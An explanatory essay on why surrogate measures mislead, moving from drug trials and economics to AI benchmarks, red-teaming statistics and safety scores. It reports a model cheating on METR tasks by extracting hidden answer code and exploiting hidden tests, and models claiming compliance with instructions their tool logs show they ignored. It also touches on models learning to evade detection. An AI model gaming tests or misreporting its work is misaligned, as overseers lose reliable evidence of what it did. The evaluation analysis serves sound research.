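| Deaths from any cause | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
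| Preliminary report | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| Final analysis | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |

The drugs even increased the kind of death doctors had hoped to prevent. In the preliminary figures, 33 patients on the two drugs died of arrhythmia or had a non-fatal cardiac arrest, compared with 9 on placebo.

Patients on the drugs had fewer premature beats, but more than twice as many of them died as patients not on the drugs. If the risk of death had depended only on the number of premature beats, in the same way with and without the drugs, we would expect fewer deaths among the treated patients. The relation that doctors had seen in untreated patients therefore did not hold for treated ones. Premature beats could still be a good way to identify which untreated patients were at risk. The *Preliminary report* left open whether the drugs would also harm other kinds of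 patient.

### A treatment that improves the surrogate and harms the patient

An invented case has the same structure. Let U be a patient's health before treatment, and let Z be 1 if she is treated and 0 if not. Treatment raises the surrogate by 1, so S = U + Z. But it also does harm by another route, so T = S − 2Z.

| Health before treatment | S untreated | T untreated | S treated | T treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
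| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Within each arm of the trial, T rises by 1 for every 1-point rise in S. Yet treatment lowers every patient's T by 1, because it raises T by 1 through the surrogate and lowers T by 2 directly. A researcher who had studied only untreated patients would have found the exact rule T = S and predicted that treatment would raise T by 1.

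Prentice's criterion fails here. A surrogate of 3 means an outcome of 3 for an untreated patient and 1 for a treated one. The target factors through the surrogate in each arm separately, but not when the domain contains both. Collecting more data on untreated patients would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong prediction. (Manheim and Garrabrant's causal Goodhart covers failures of this type, in which the intervention changes the relation.)

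A high correlation between S and T does not rule out harm either. If health before treatment has a standard deviation of 10 and a random half of the patients receive the treatment, S and T have a correlation of 0.995 across the trial. Differences between patients account for most of this correlation and hide the treatment's harm.

### Checking the criterion

To check Prentice's criterion, researchers need to know the true endpoint under each treatment, which is the very thing they hoped not to wait for. Even then, one trial is rarely enough. Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues (2002), in *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials*, set out the usual four tests:

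- the treatment affects the surrogate
- the treatment affects the true endpoint
- the surrogate is associated with the true endpoint
- after adjustment for the surrogate, the treatment has no remaining effect on the true endpoint

The last test is a problem because a surrogate passes it when the result is non-significant. Such a result may mean that the surrogate captures the whole effect, or only that the trial had too few patients to detect the rest. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* gives lack of statistical power as a main reason why validation within a single trial is hard.

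Freedman and colleagues tried to replace this yes-or-no test with the "proportion explained", (β − β′)/β, where β is the treatment's total effect on T and β′ is the effect that remains after adjusting for S. Molenberghs and colleagues object that this isn't a proportion, since it can take any value. In the invented case above, β is −1 and β′ is −2, so the "proportion explained" is −100%.

They also argue that the criterion can reject a surrogate that works well. Suppose S = Z + e and T = Z + 2e, where e is the variation between patients. Then T = 2S − Z, so at any given value of S treated patients have a lower T. The criterion therefore fails, and the proportion explained is 200%. Yet the treatment raises both S and T by 1, and S and Z together determine T.

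Molenberghs and colleagues prefer to combine many trials. They estimate the treatment's effects on S and T in each trial, then check how well the effect on S predicts the effect on T across trials. This separates two questions that are mixed together in a single correlation: whether patients with a better surrogate do better, and whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. In the invented case, the answer to the first question is yes, but no amount of evidence for it would have answered the second.

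With several trials, researchers can also estimate the "surrogate threshold effect", the smallest effect on the surrogate that would justify concluding that the treatment improves the true endpoint (Weir and Taylor, 2022, *Informed decision‐making*). All this depends on the trials being alike, so trials of similar drugs provide little evidence about a drug that works differently.

Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that met his criterion. He cited a large trial of heart disease prevention in which the intervention group had lower risk factors, including blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol, but not the expected reduction in deaths from coronary heart disease. He suggested that lowering a risk factor may take years to have its full benefit and may never undo the earlier damage. A man who has just lowered his cholesterol may therefore be at greater risk than a man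 with the same reading who never had high cholesterol.

### The surrogate paradox

In the examples so far, the treatment also affected the outcome by a second route that bypassed the surrogate. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) showed in *Criteria for surrogate end points* that even without such a route, a treatment can have a positive effect on the surrogate, and the surrogate a positive effect on the outcome, while the treatment has a negative effect on the outcome. They call this combination of effects the *surrogate paradox*. It can happen even with surrogates that meet Prentice's criterion.

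A treatment can raise the average score and lower average survival even if it affects survival only through the score. In an invented example, a kidney function score can be 0, 2 or 5, and patients with these scores live for 0, 8 and 10 more years respectively. Without treatment, every patient scores 2. With treatment, half fall to 0 and half rise to 5. The average score rises from 2 to 2.5, but average survival drops from 8 years to 5. The score determines survival exactly, and patients with higher scores always live longer. The averages move in opposite directions because a patient who falls from 2 to 0 loses eight years, while one who rises from 2 to 5 gains only two.

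Hidden differences between patients can cause the same reversal when the surrogate has only two values. Suppose doctors can't tell two types of patient apart, and a blood marker is either good or bad.

| Type | Share of patients | Marker without treatment | Marker with treatment | Survival if good | Survival if bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 70% | Bad | Good | 50% | 50% |
| Rare | 30% | Good | Bad | 90% | 20% |

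Treatment raises the share of patients with a good marker from 30% to 70%. Giving everyone a good marker instead of a bad one would raise average survival by 21 percentage points. But treatment lowers survival from 62% to 41%, because it improves the marker in patients whose survival doesn't depend on it and worsens it in patients whose survival does. Patients with a good marker survive more often in both arms, so nobody would have noticed the harm from the correlation between marker and survival.

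VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, proved that the paradox requires at least one of three things:

- a direct effect of the treatment on the outcome, opposite to its effect through the surrogate
- confounding between surrogate and outcome, meaning that some other factor influences both
- a lack of transitivity, meaning that the treatment doesn't improve the surrogate in all the patients for whom a better surrogate improves the outcome

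A researcher who can exclude all three can safely infer the direction of the treatment's effect from the surrogate. The kidney case has only the lack of transitivity. The two-type case also has confounding, because the type influences both the marker and survival.

Nobody can observe directly which patients would have responded otherwise, so it helps to have conditions on quantities that a randomised trial can estimate. Let m₁(s) and m₀(s) be the average outcomes of treated and untreated patients whose surrogate is s. Treatment can't lower the average outcome if the following hold:

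1. m₀(s) never falls as s rises.
2. m₁(s) is at least m₀(s) for every s.
3. For every s, treated patients are at least as likely as untreated ones to have a surrogate above s.

Condition 2 implies that the average outcome of treated patients is at least what it would be if they had the untreated patients' outcomes at each value of s. Conditions 1 and 3 imply that this hypothetical average is at least the average outcome of untreated patients. The kidney case breaks condition 3. The two-type case breaks condition 2 because, among patients with a good marker, 50% of the treated survive, compared with 90% of the untreated.

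*Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) discusses conditions of this kind, which Wang and Taylor proposed in 2002, and notes that they are sufficient but not necessary. It adds that confirming them in one study protects the next only if the functions m₁ and m₀ stay exactly the same, which it describes as unlikely in reality.

### Combining several short-term measures

Economists face the same delay when they study, for instance, whether job training raises employment a decade later. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term outcomes into one prediction of the long-term outcome. In earlier records that contain both, they estimate

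μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

the average long-term outcome Y for people with short-term outcomes s and background characteristics x. They then apply this function to everyone in the experiment and compare the average prediction for people who had the treatment with that for people who did not.

As an invented example, suppose the probability of employment after nine years, estimated from the records, is 0.30 + 0.05q + 0.02w, where q is the number of quarters a person worked out of the first six and w is her monthly pay in hundreds of dollars. Trainees in the experiment average 4 quarters and $1,000 in monthly pay, so their predicted probability is 0.70. Other participants average 3 quarters and $900, so theirs is 0.63. The estimated long-term effect of training is therefore 7 percentage points.

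The preprint *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the three assumptions behind the method. *Unconfoundedness* means that treatment in the experiment is as good as random, given the background characteristics. *Surrogacy* is Prentice's criterion applied to the whole set of short-term outcomes, given the same characteristics. *Comparability* means that people with the same short-term outcomes and characteristics have the same distribution of long-term outcomes in the earlier records as in the experiment.

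Adding measures makes surrogacy more plausible, because the set covers more of the routes by which a treatment can act. It doesn't necessarily remove confounding, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains. For example, motivated people may find work early and keep it longer. If training gets less motivated people into early jobs, they will have the same short-term record as the motivated people in the old data but will not stay employed as long. The index then overestimates the benefit of training, even if all of it comes through early employment.

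Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job training experiment in California with nine years of results. They report that employment in the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the effect on long-term average employment, with standard errors 35% smaller. The estimate is more precise because the method ignores variation in long-term employment that is unrelated to the short-term measures. Standard errors don't include bias from false assumptions, so smaller ones are an advantage only if surrogacy and comparability are at least roughly true.

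*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared the index with the revenue a business earned over 18 months. From the second month on, effects estimated from the index were indistinguishable from those estimated from the real revenue. Targeting by short-term revenue alone did not detectably improve on the existing policy, whereas targeting by the index gave a better result. Both tests are encouraging, but each covers only one setting, in which the old relation happened to persist.

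Companies often use a looser method. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, found that people also use "surrogate index" for any function of short-run effects that they treat as an estimate of a long-run effect. The simplest is an "autosurrogate", the short-run effect on a metric, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor. If people click 2% more in the first week and the factor is one half, the company expects 1% more clicks in the long run. The same factor has to be right for every new feature the company tests, including features that annoy people only after a month.

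### The Lucas critique

Comparability can fail because people change their behaviour in response to a policy. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that economists could not predict the effects of a new policy from relations they had estimated under the old one. Those relations depend on people's decisions, which depend on what people expect the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations, and so changes the relations. This argument became known as the Lucas critique.

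The standard example is inflation and unemployment. Suppose firms hire more when prices rise faster than they expected, because each firm mistakes some of the general rise for extra demand for its own product. In numbers,

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation),

with everything in per cent. For years inflation varies around 2%, and everyone expects 2%. An economist who examines this period will find that unemployment equals 6 minus half of inflation, and the finding will be correct. A government then reads off that inflation of 6% would bring unemployment down to 3%. It does so at first, but once people expect 6%, unemployment returns to 5% and only the inflation remains.

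The equation that included expectations held throughout, while the shorter one that left them out changed. Lucas therefore wanted economists to model what stays the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the technology available to firms, and to derive behaviour from that. This approach depends on those things actually staying the same. The critique does not imply that every estimated relation will break. A small or temporary policy change may hardly affect what people expect, and the old relation then remains a good guide.

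The relation between a proxy and its target can break because people react to a policy, but it can also break without such a reaction. In the heart trial, the harm from the drugs did not depend on patients anticipating anything. In both cases, the data came from a period or a group without the intervention, so they could not show whether the relation would hold under it.

### New training methods

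When an AI developer adopts a new training method, the method is the treatment, the benchmark score is the surrogate, and the failure rate in use is the true endpoint. Prentice's criterion requires that models with the same score have the same distribution of failure rates, whichever method produced them. Data on existing models can't establish this if one method produced them all.

The earlier developer's ten past models all failed twice as often on medical requests as on coding requests, so a model with a score of 0.90 would fail on 13.3% of medical requests. Suppose the developer then adds a round of training on coding problems, and the next model fails on 2% of coding requests and 14% of medical ones, for a score of 0.92. If the two-to-one ratio still held, the medical failure rate would have fallen to 10.7%, but it has risen to 14%. The ratio was exact for all ten past models and changed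 because of the new training method.

Validating a score on existing models therefore doesn't justify relying on it after the training method changes, unless someone shows that the relation between score and failures still holds. The most direct way to show this is to train some models by the new method and measure both their scores and their failures. A developer with a long history of changes could also treat each change like one of the trials that Molenberghs and colleagues combine, and check whether changes that raised the score more also reduced failures more.

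The more a new method differs from the old one, the more new evidence is needed. Prentice thought that a surrogate established for one screening programme might serve for a range of similar programmes. By the same reasoning, a slightly longer run of the same training needs less checking than a method that rewards the model for the score itself, which creates a new way to get a high score. In either case, two or three new models that fit the old rule are weak evidence, because such a small test could easily miss a change in the relation.

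## What tests of AI systems show

The most useful tests measure both a score and a target on the same AI systems, to show whether systems with equal scores differ on the target. Other tests score one system in several ways, to show how much the results depend on the scoring rule. Some papers also state theorems about scores, but these apply to a real model only if it meets their assumptions.

### One set of runs, three time horizons

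METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, summarises a model's ability at software tasks by its *time horizon*. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. On one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On others it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

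| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The model and its runs are the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the scoring rule. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with exploits that may work only inside the test. Discarding the runs with cheating left METR with no data on several informative long tasks.

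METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. Its non-disclosure agreement required OpenAI to approve the post, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

None of the three horizons shows how often the model cheats, which may matter more than the horizons do to a company that wants to leave the model unsupervised. Under its usual rule, METR gives the same mark to a model that gives up on a task and a model that cheats on it.

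Counting the detected cheating separately helps, but the count has a similar weakness, because a model that hides its misbehaviour can have the same count of zero as a model that behaves well. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so open, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It said it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection.

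### Horizons at 50% and 80%

A company may need a model that succeeds four times in five. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that both the 50% and the 80% horizon come from one curve, fitted to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. In METR (2026), a March post on its statistical methods, the predicted chance of success on a task of length t is

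1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting this to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h · (1/4)^(1/β). The 50% horizon therefore determines the 80% horizon only for models with the same β.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR originally estimated the model's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% reliability and 27 minutes for 80%. The formula gives a β of about 0.58 for these figures. A model with the same 50% horizon and a β of 1 would have an 80% horizon of 72 minutes. Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon that METR had recorded, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models, so a buyer who needed 80% reliability would have seen little progress.

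Some of this difference may come from the curve instead of the model. METR tried changing the data for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This change could only improve the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the curve slope gently, which raised its estimate for long tasks. Without them the curve became steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Even the direction of a change in the 50% horizon can therefore be misleading.

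METR also compared how well different curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. The best used the same β for every model, which suggests that the differences in β between models are hard to distinguish from noise. The data are too limited to show whether β is the same for all models, but if it were, the 50% horizon would determine the 80% horizon.

The measured horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. For Opus 4.6, leaving out the tasks METR has published cut the 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR suspects the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can affect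 the result.

A success rate of one half can also result from different patterns of failure. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only on the tasks with mixed results. A user would gain much more from retrying with a model that had the same overall success rate but mixed results on every task.

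### Equal accuracy under stress tests

D'Amour and colleagues (2020) tested whether models with equal scores behave alike, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained groups of models that differed only in details such as the random numbers used at the start of training. Within a group, the models had nearly equal accuracy on *held-out* data, which resemble the training data but are not used in training. They differed much more on stress tests. For example, image classifiers varied in how well they handled corrupted pictures, and models that detect eye disease varied on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

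Here the summary is held-out accuracy and the target is accuracy under the new conditions. The models are close to being refuting pairs, and this happened by chance, without anyone selecting for a misleading score. The experiments used older and much smaller systems than current language models, so they show that this can happen in real training but not how often it happens today.

### What a model reports and what it does

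An instruction can specify a method as well as a result. For example, an auditor might ask an AI assistant to open 50 files one at a time instead of using a tool that summarises them all at once. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026), a single-author preprint, compares what models wrote about following such instructions with a log of the tools they used. The *compliance gap* is the share of sessions in which a model claimed to comply minus the share in which it complied.

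The main experiment tested six models, all released in 2024 or 2025, on a set of 50 files. Under the default wording, no model followed the required method in any of the 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to use the method in all ten of its sessions, so the gap between its rates of agreement and compliance was 100 percentage points.

This result depends heavily on the wording. Shin's default instruction is "check these files", while another version adds "do NOT batch read". With that ban, compliance was between 90% and 100% for four of the six models, but 10% for Llama 3.3 70B and zero for GPT-4o. One correction during a session produced compliance in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it. The default result is therefore evidence of a common habit that users can often change.

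Compliance also varied with the kind of task.

| Instruction | Mean compliance across six models |
|---|---|
| Read each file individually | 0% |
| Find and mask personal data before analysing it | 4% |
| Read three sources individually, then compare them | 20% |
| Read a file and report on it before going on | 63% |
| Record a reason for each decision | 97% |

The averages hide large differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4 always followed the instruction to compare three sources, while three other models never did. A developer who knew only that a model ignored the instruction about individual files could not predict how it would handle the other tasks.

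Shin attributes the pattern to training that rewards helpful-looking text, since written reasons make an answer look better and masking personal data does not. This is plausible, but no experiment varied the reward to test it. The available tools also affect compliance, which rose from 0% to about 75% when Shin removed the tools that let a model avoid reading the files itself. But tools cannot fully explain the pattern, because models also skipped the masking step in a task that offered no such shortcut.

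Ten volunteers then judged 29 items from the text, without the logs. Shin excludes one who had information about the tools. The other nine agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, and by majority vote they identified none of the 15 compliant sessions. Shin takes this to confirm that text cannot reveal the gap.

However, a complete lack of information would not by itself explain why the group missed all 15. Verdicts chosen at random from the three possible labels would all be wrong only about once in 440 attempts. The volunteers may have shared a tendency to label compliant sessions as something else. In preliminary tests, language models judging the same text averaged between 40% and 53% correct, and the best reached 60%, compared with 33% for guessing. The text therefore probably contained some information about what the models had done, but too little for a reliable audit.

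### Two theorems about the compliance gap

Shin also states two theorems. According to the first, a compliance gap is inevitable when training rewards only text. The theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the text, that what the user wants depends only on behaviour, and that behaviour can vary while the text stays the same.

These assumptions imply that the reward cannot determine what the user gets. Suppose two models both write "I read every file", but only one of them did. They earn the same reward but are not equally useful. A gap between reward and usefulness follows only if training tends to produce the model that did not read the files, which the assumptions do not imply. The last step of the proof adds that behaviour will favour shortcuts because they take less work. This may well be true of many training methods, but it is a further, empirical assumption.

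An earlier step wrongly treats a reward as determining the user's benefit if nobody can raise the reward while lowering the benefit. The race record described earlier, which lists only the winner, is a counterexample. The theorem's third assumption also fits the main result poorly, because compliance was zero in all 60 default sessions and so did not vary.

According to the second theorem, nobody can detect the gap from the text. The proof applies the data processing inequality to the *residual*, the part of behaviour that the text does not predict, to argue that no reading of the text reveals it. This argument requires the residual to be statistically independent of the text.

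This is a very strong requirement when behaviour is either compliant (1) or not (0). Suppose one kind of reply accompanies compliance 90% of the time and another 50% of the time. The residual is 0.1 or −0.9 after the first kind and 0.5 or −0.5 after the second. Its possible values depend on the reply, so it is not independent of the text. Independence holds only if the text fully determines compliance or if the chance of compliance is the same for every reply. In the second case, the text was already useless for predicting compliance, so the theorem assumes its conclusion.

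Detection can still be possible when the gap is positive. Someone who knows that Claude Sonnet 4 never complied under the default wording can correctly predict from its promise that it did not comply. The factorisation criterion still applies, so if two sessions have identical text but different logs, no reader of the text can tell them apart. How often that happens has to be measured. An auditor might reduce such cases by asking for details that a model could give only after reading each file.

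### A red-team test with no failures

*Red-teaming* means trying to make a model produce harmful output. When a red-team test finds no failures, the summary is a count of zero and the target is the rate of harm. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, another single-author preprint, Kaur (2026) calculates what such a result establishes.

The earlier calculation for error-free trials applies here. If each prompt independently has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that n prompts produce none is 0.99^n, which first drops below 5% at 299 prompts. At a rate of 0.1%, it takes 2,995 prompts.

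A regulator may instead want to compare two possible harm rates, p and p/2. Each clean prompt multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by (1 − p)/(1 − p/2), which is slightly less than 1. The AdvBench benchmark, for example, has 520 prompts. If rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely before testing, clean results on all 520 reduce the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, that probability falls only to about 44%.

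| Purpose of the clean result | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most a 5% chance of missing a harm rate of p | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Shift the odds between p and p/2 tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Shift those odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

A regulator needs the hundredfold shift if the two rates start out equally likely and releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one. AdvBench is large enough for the two less demanding purposes at a failure rate of 1%, but for none of them at 0.1%. If testers see no failures in its 520 prompts, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.57%. Kaur recommends publishing this limit instead of saying only that testers saw no harmful output.

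Kaur also writes that a clean result can outweigh a single failure, but this depends on the failure rates being compared. At rates of 1% and 0.5%, one failure in 520 prompts is evidence for the lower rate, because even at that rate we would expect two or three, and a clean result is stronger evidence for it. At 0.1% and 0.05%, a single failure favours the higher rate, and it is stronger evidence than a clean result would be for the lower one. A reproduced failure also proves that the model is capable of that harm, and no number of clean prompts can rule out that capability.

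These calculations assume independent trials, but benchmark designers often write many prompts from one template. A standard correction, which Kaur treats as an approximation, divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would be equivalent to about 274 independent ones, and the limit of 0.57% would rise to roughly 1.1%.

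Test results also depend on whether harm is counted per prompt or per response. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and found a harmful response to four of the prompts. If a prompt counted whenever at least one of its responses was harmful, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%. The number of prompts with a harmful response therefore does not determine the rate per response, which matters because users receive responses one at a time.

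A result from even a large, independent sample applies only to the kind of prompt tested. Kaur compared two harm benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. A clean result on such benchmarks therefore needs a separate argument before anyone applies it to the public. The benchmarks may still resemble real attacks, because the queries came from ordinary use.

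For very rare harms, Kaur proves that no fixed set of prompts within a given budget can provide the required evidence. The proof covers independent trials and does not exclude better methods of attack. Suppose a skilled team can break 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If dangerous models responded harmfully to 0.1% of ordinary prompts and acceptable models to 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 such prompts without a harmful response to provide as much evidence. If the team can also break 85% of acceptable models, its failure reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5. These success rates are invented, and measuring the real ones requires reference models that are known to be dangerous or acceptable.

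### Scores that separate safe models from altered ones

*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) uses such reference models to test a safety score. It considers a Norwegian public agency that has to choose a language model when no suitable safety benchmark exists in Norwegian. In the paper's tool, SimpleAudit, one model plays the user in a set of risky scenarios, the model under test replies, and a third model judges how serious any failure is. The score is the average severity rating, converted to a scale from 0 to 100 on which higher is safer.

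They compared safe models of three sizes with versions altered to remove the tendency to refuse harmful requests. They ran each version ten times, using the largest local models as auditor and judge. For two of the sizes, every run of the safe version scored higher than every run of the altered one. For the third, the safe run scored higher in 98% of the possible pairs of safe and altered runs. With other reliable combinations of auditor and judge, the figure was never below 89%.

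This is good evidence that the score responds to a real difference in safety. The score comes close to determining the target if the domain contains only these models and the target is whether someone has removed a model's refusals. But removing refusals is a drastic change. The result does not show whether the score can detect a small difference between two carefully trained models, or how much harm either would do in use. Gautam and colleagues state that they validated the instrument but not its relation to safety in a particular public service.

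The scores also depended on the auditor and the judge. Gautam and colleagues measured how strongly each component affected the score, after allowing for the others, and report 0.52 for the model under test, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. (These figures need not add up to 1.) When they included a stronger commercial model as auditor and judge, the auditor's figure rose to 0.39 and that of the model under test fell to 0.46. Gautam and colleagues therefore allow comparisons only between scores from the same set-up.

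Repeating the test made the score more stable. A single run of a safe model was typically 8.3 points from the average of ten runs, while an average of nine runs was within 0.9 points. Some of this improvement is automatic, because the smaller averages used the same ten runs. Comparing them with the average of ten new runs would be a stricter test.

### How much one capability factor explains

A single score would also be more useful if most differences between models came from one underlying ability. The research institute Epoch AI found evidence of such an ability in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). Models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on others, so one general factor accounted for much of the variation in scores. A second factor distinguished Anthropic's Claude models, which were relatively good at tasks that require acting over many steps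 and relatively weak at mathematics and vision.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) examined what a general factor means for safety tests. They summarised each model's capability by the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captured the most variation, then compared it with scores on safety benchmarks. Many safety scores rose strongly with capability, but others did not. They warned that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress in safety. The earlier finding about the BBQ bias test raises the same concern.

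When a capability score correlates strongly with a safety benchmark, the score can help to predict the benchmark result, but the benchmark then adds little information beyond the score. The correlation is not evidence about harm in use unless someone has also measured that harm.

A general factor can also explain much less of the variation among the best models than among all models. In an invented example, a safety target equals capability plus an independent part with a standard deviation of 3. If capability has a standard deviation of 10 across all models, it accounts for 92% of the variation in the target. If a buyer considers only leading models, and capability has a standard deviation of 2 among them, capability accounts for 31%.

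Real benchmarks often distinguish poorly between leading models. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a preprint on 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high *saturation* in 29, meaning that the top models' scores were close together. They also cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A small difference between two leading models may therefore be noise, and equal scores are weak evidence that the models are alike.

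### Remedies and the evidence for them

Publishing a profile of scores preserves differences that an average or a single ranking hides. In the Norwegian study, Gautam and colleagues compared two models, Borealis and Gemma 3, and found that which model was safer depended on the kind of scenario and the measure of risk. Based on an exploratory audit of ten models, Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting capability, resistance to misuse and the developer's safety disclosures separately. Neither study tested whether people who receive a profile choose safer models. Each score in a profile also needs enough data, so splitting a small test into many categories can replace one fairly reliable score with several unreliable ones.

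A second source of observations can distinguish systems that the first cannot. Shin reports that automatic scoring of the tool logs agreed with human reference labels at least 95% of the time, compared with 60% for the best model that read only the text. The comparison favours the logs because Shin defines compliance by what they contain. The logs would be less useful for judging something they do not record, such as whether the model understood the files. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol independently supports looking beyond the final result, since automatic checks and human review of the runs reduced the time horizon from over 270 hours to 11.3 hours.

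The additional source can lose its value if developers train models to look good on it. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, because such training could teach the model to conceal its intentions.

Critical failures need a separate check because the average score can be good despite them. Gautam and colleagues report the share of scenarios with the most severe rating alongside the average score. They also found that the judge can underrate the severity of such failures. Of the cases that a much stronger model rated critical or highly severe, their smallest judge rated 44% as minor or acceptable. The figure was about 10% for the two larger local judges and 4% when the strongest model was compared with itself.

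A separate check can still be too small. The Norwegian test has eight scenarios, so ten runs produce 80 results. If all 80 were independent and none was critical, the 95% upper limit on the critical rate would be about 3.7%. But the results come from repeating the same eight scenarios, and more repeats cannot show what would happen in a new scenario.

Kaur proposes that developers publish the number of trials and failures, the unit they counted, how closely related the trials were, and how often the same procedure succeeds against a model known to be dangerous. In a preliminary review of nine public reports by AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator. Readers could use the proposed figures to calculate which harm rates a test rules out, though publishing them would not make a small test stronger.
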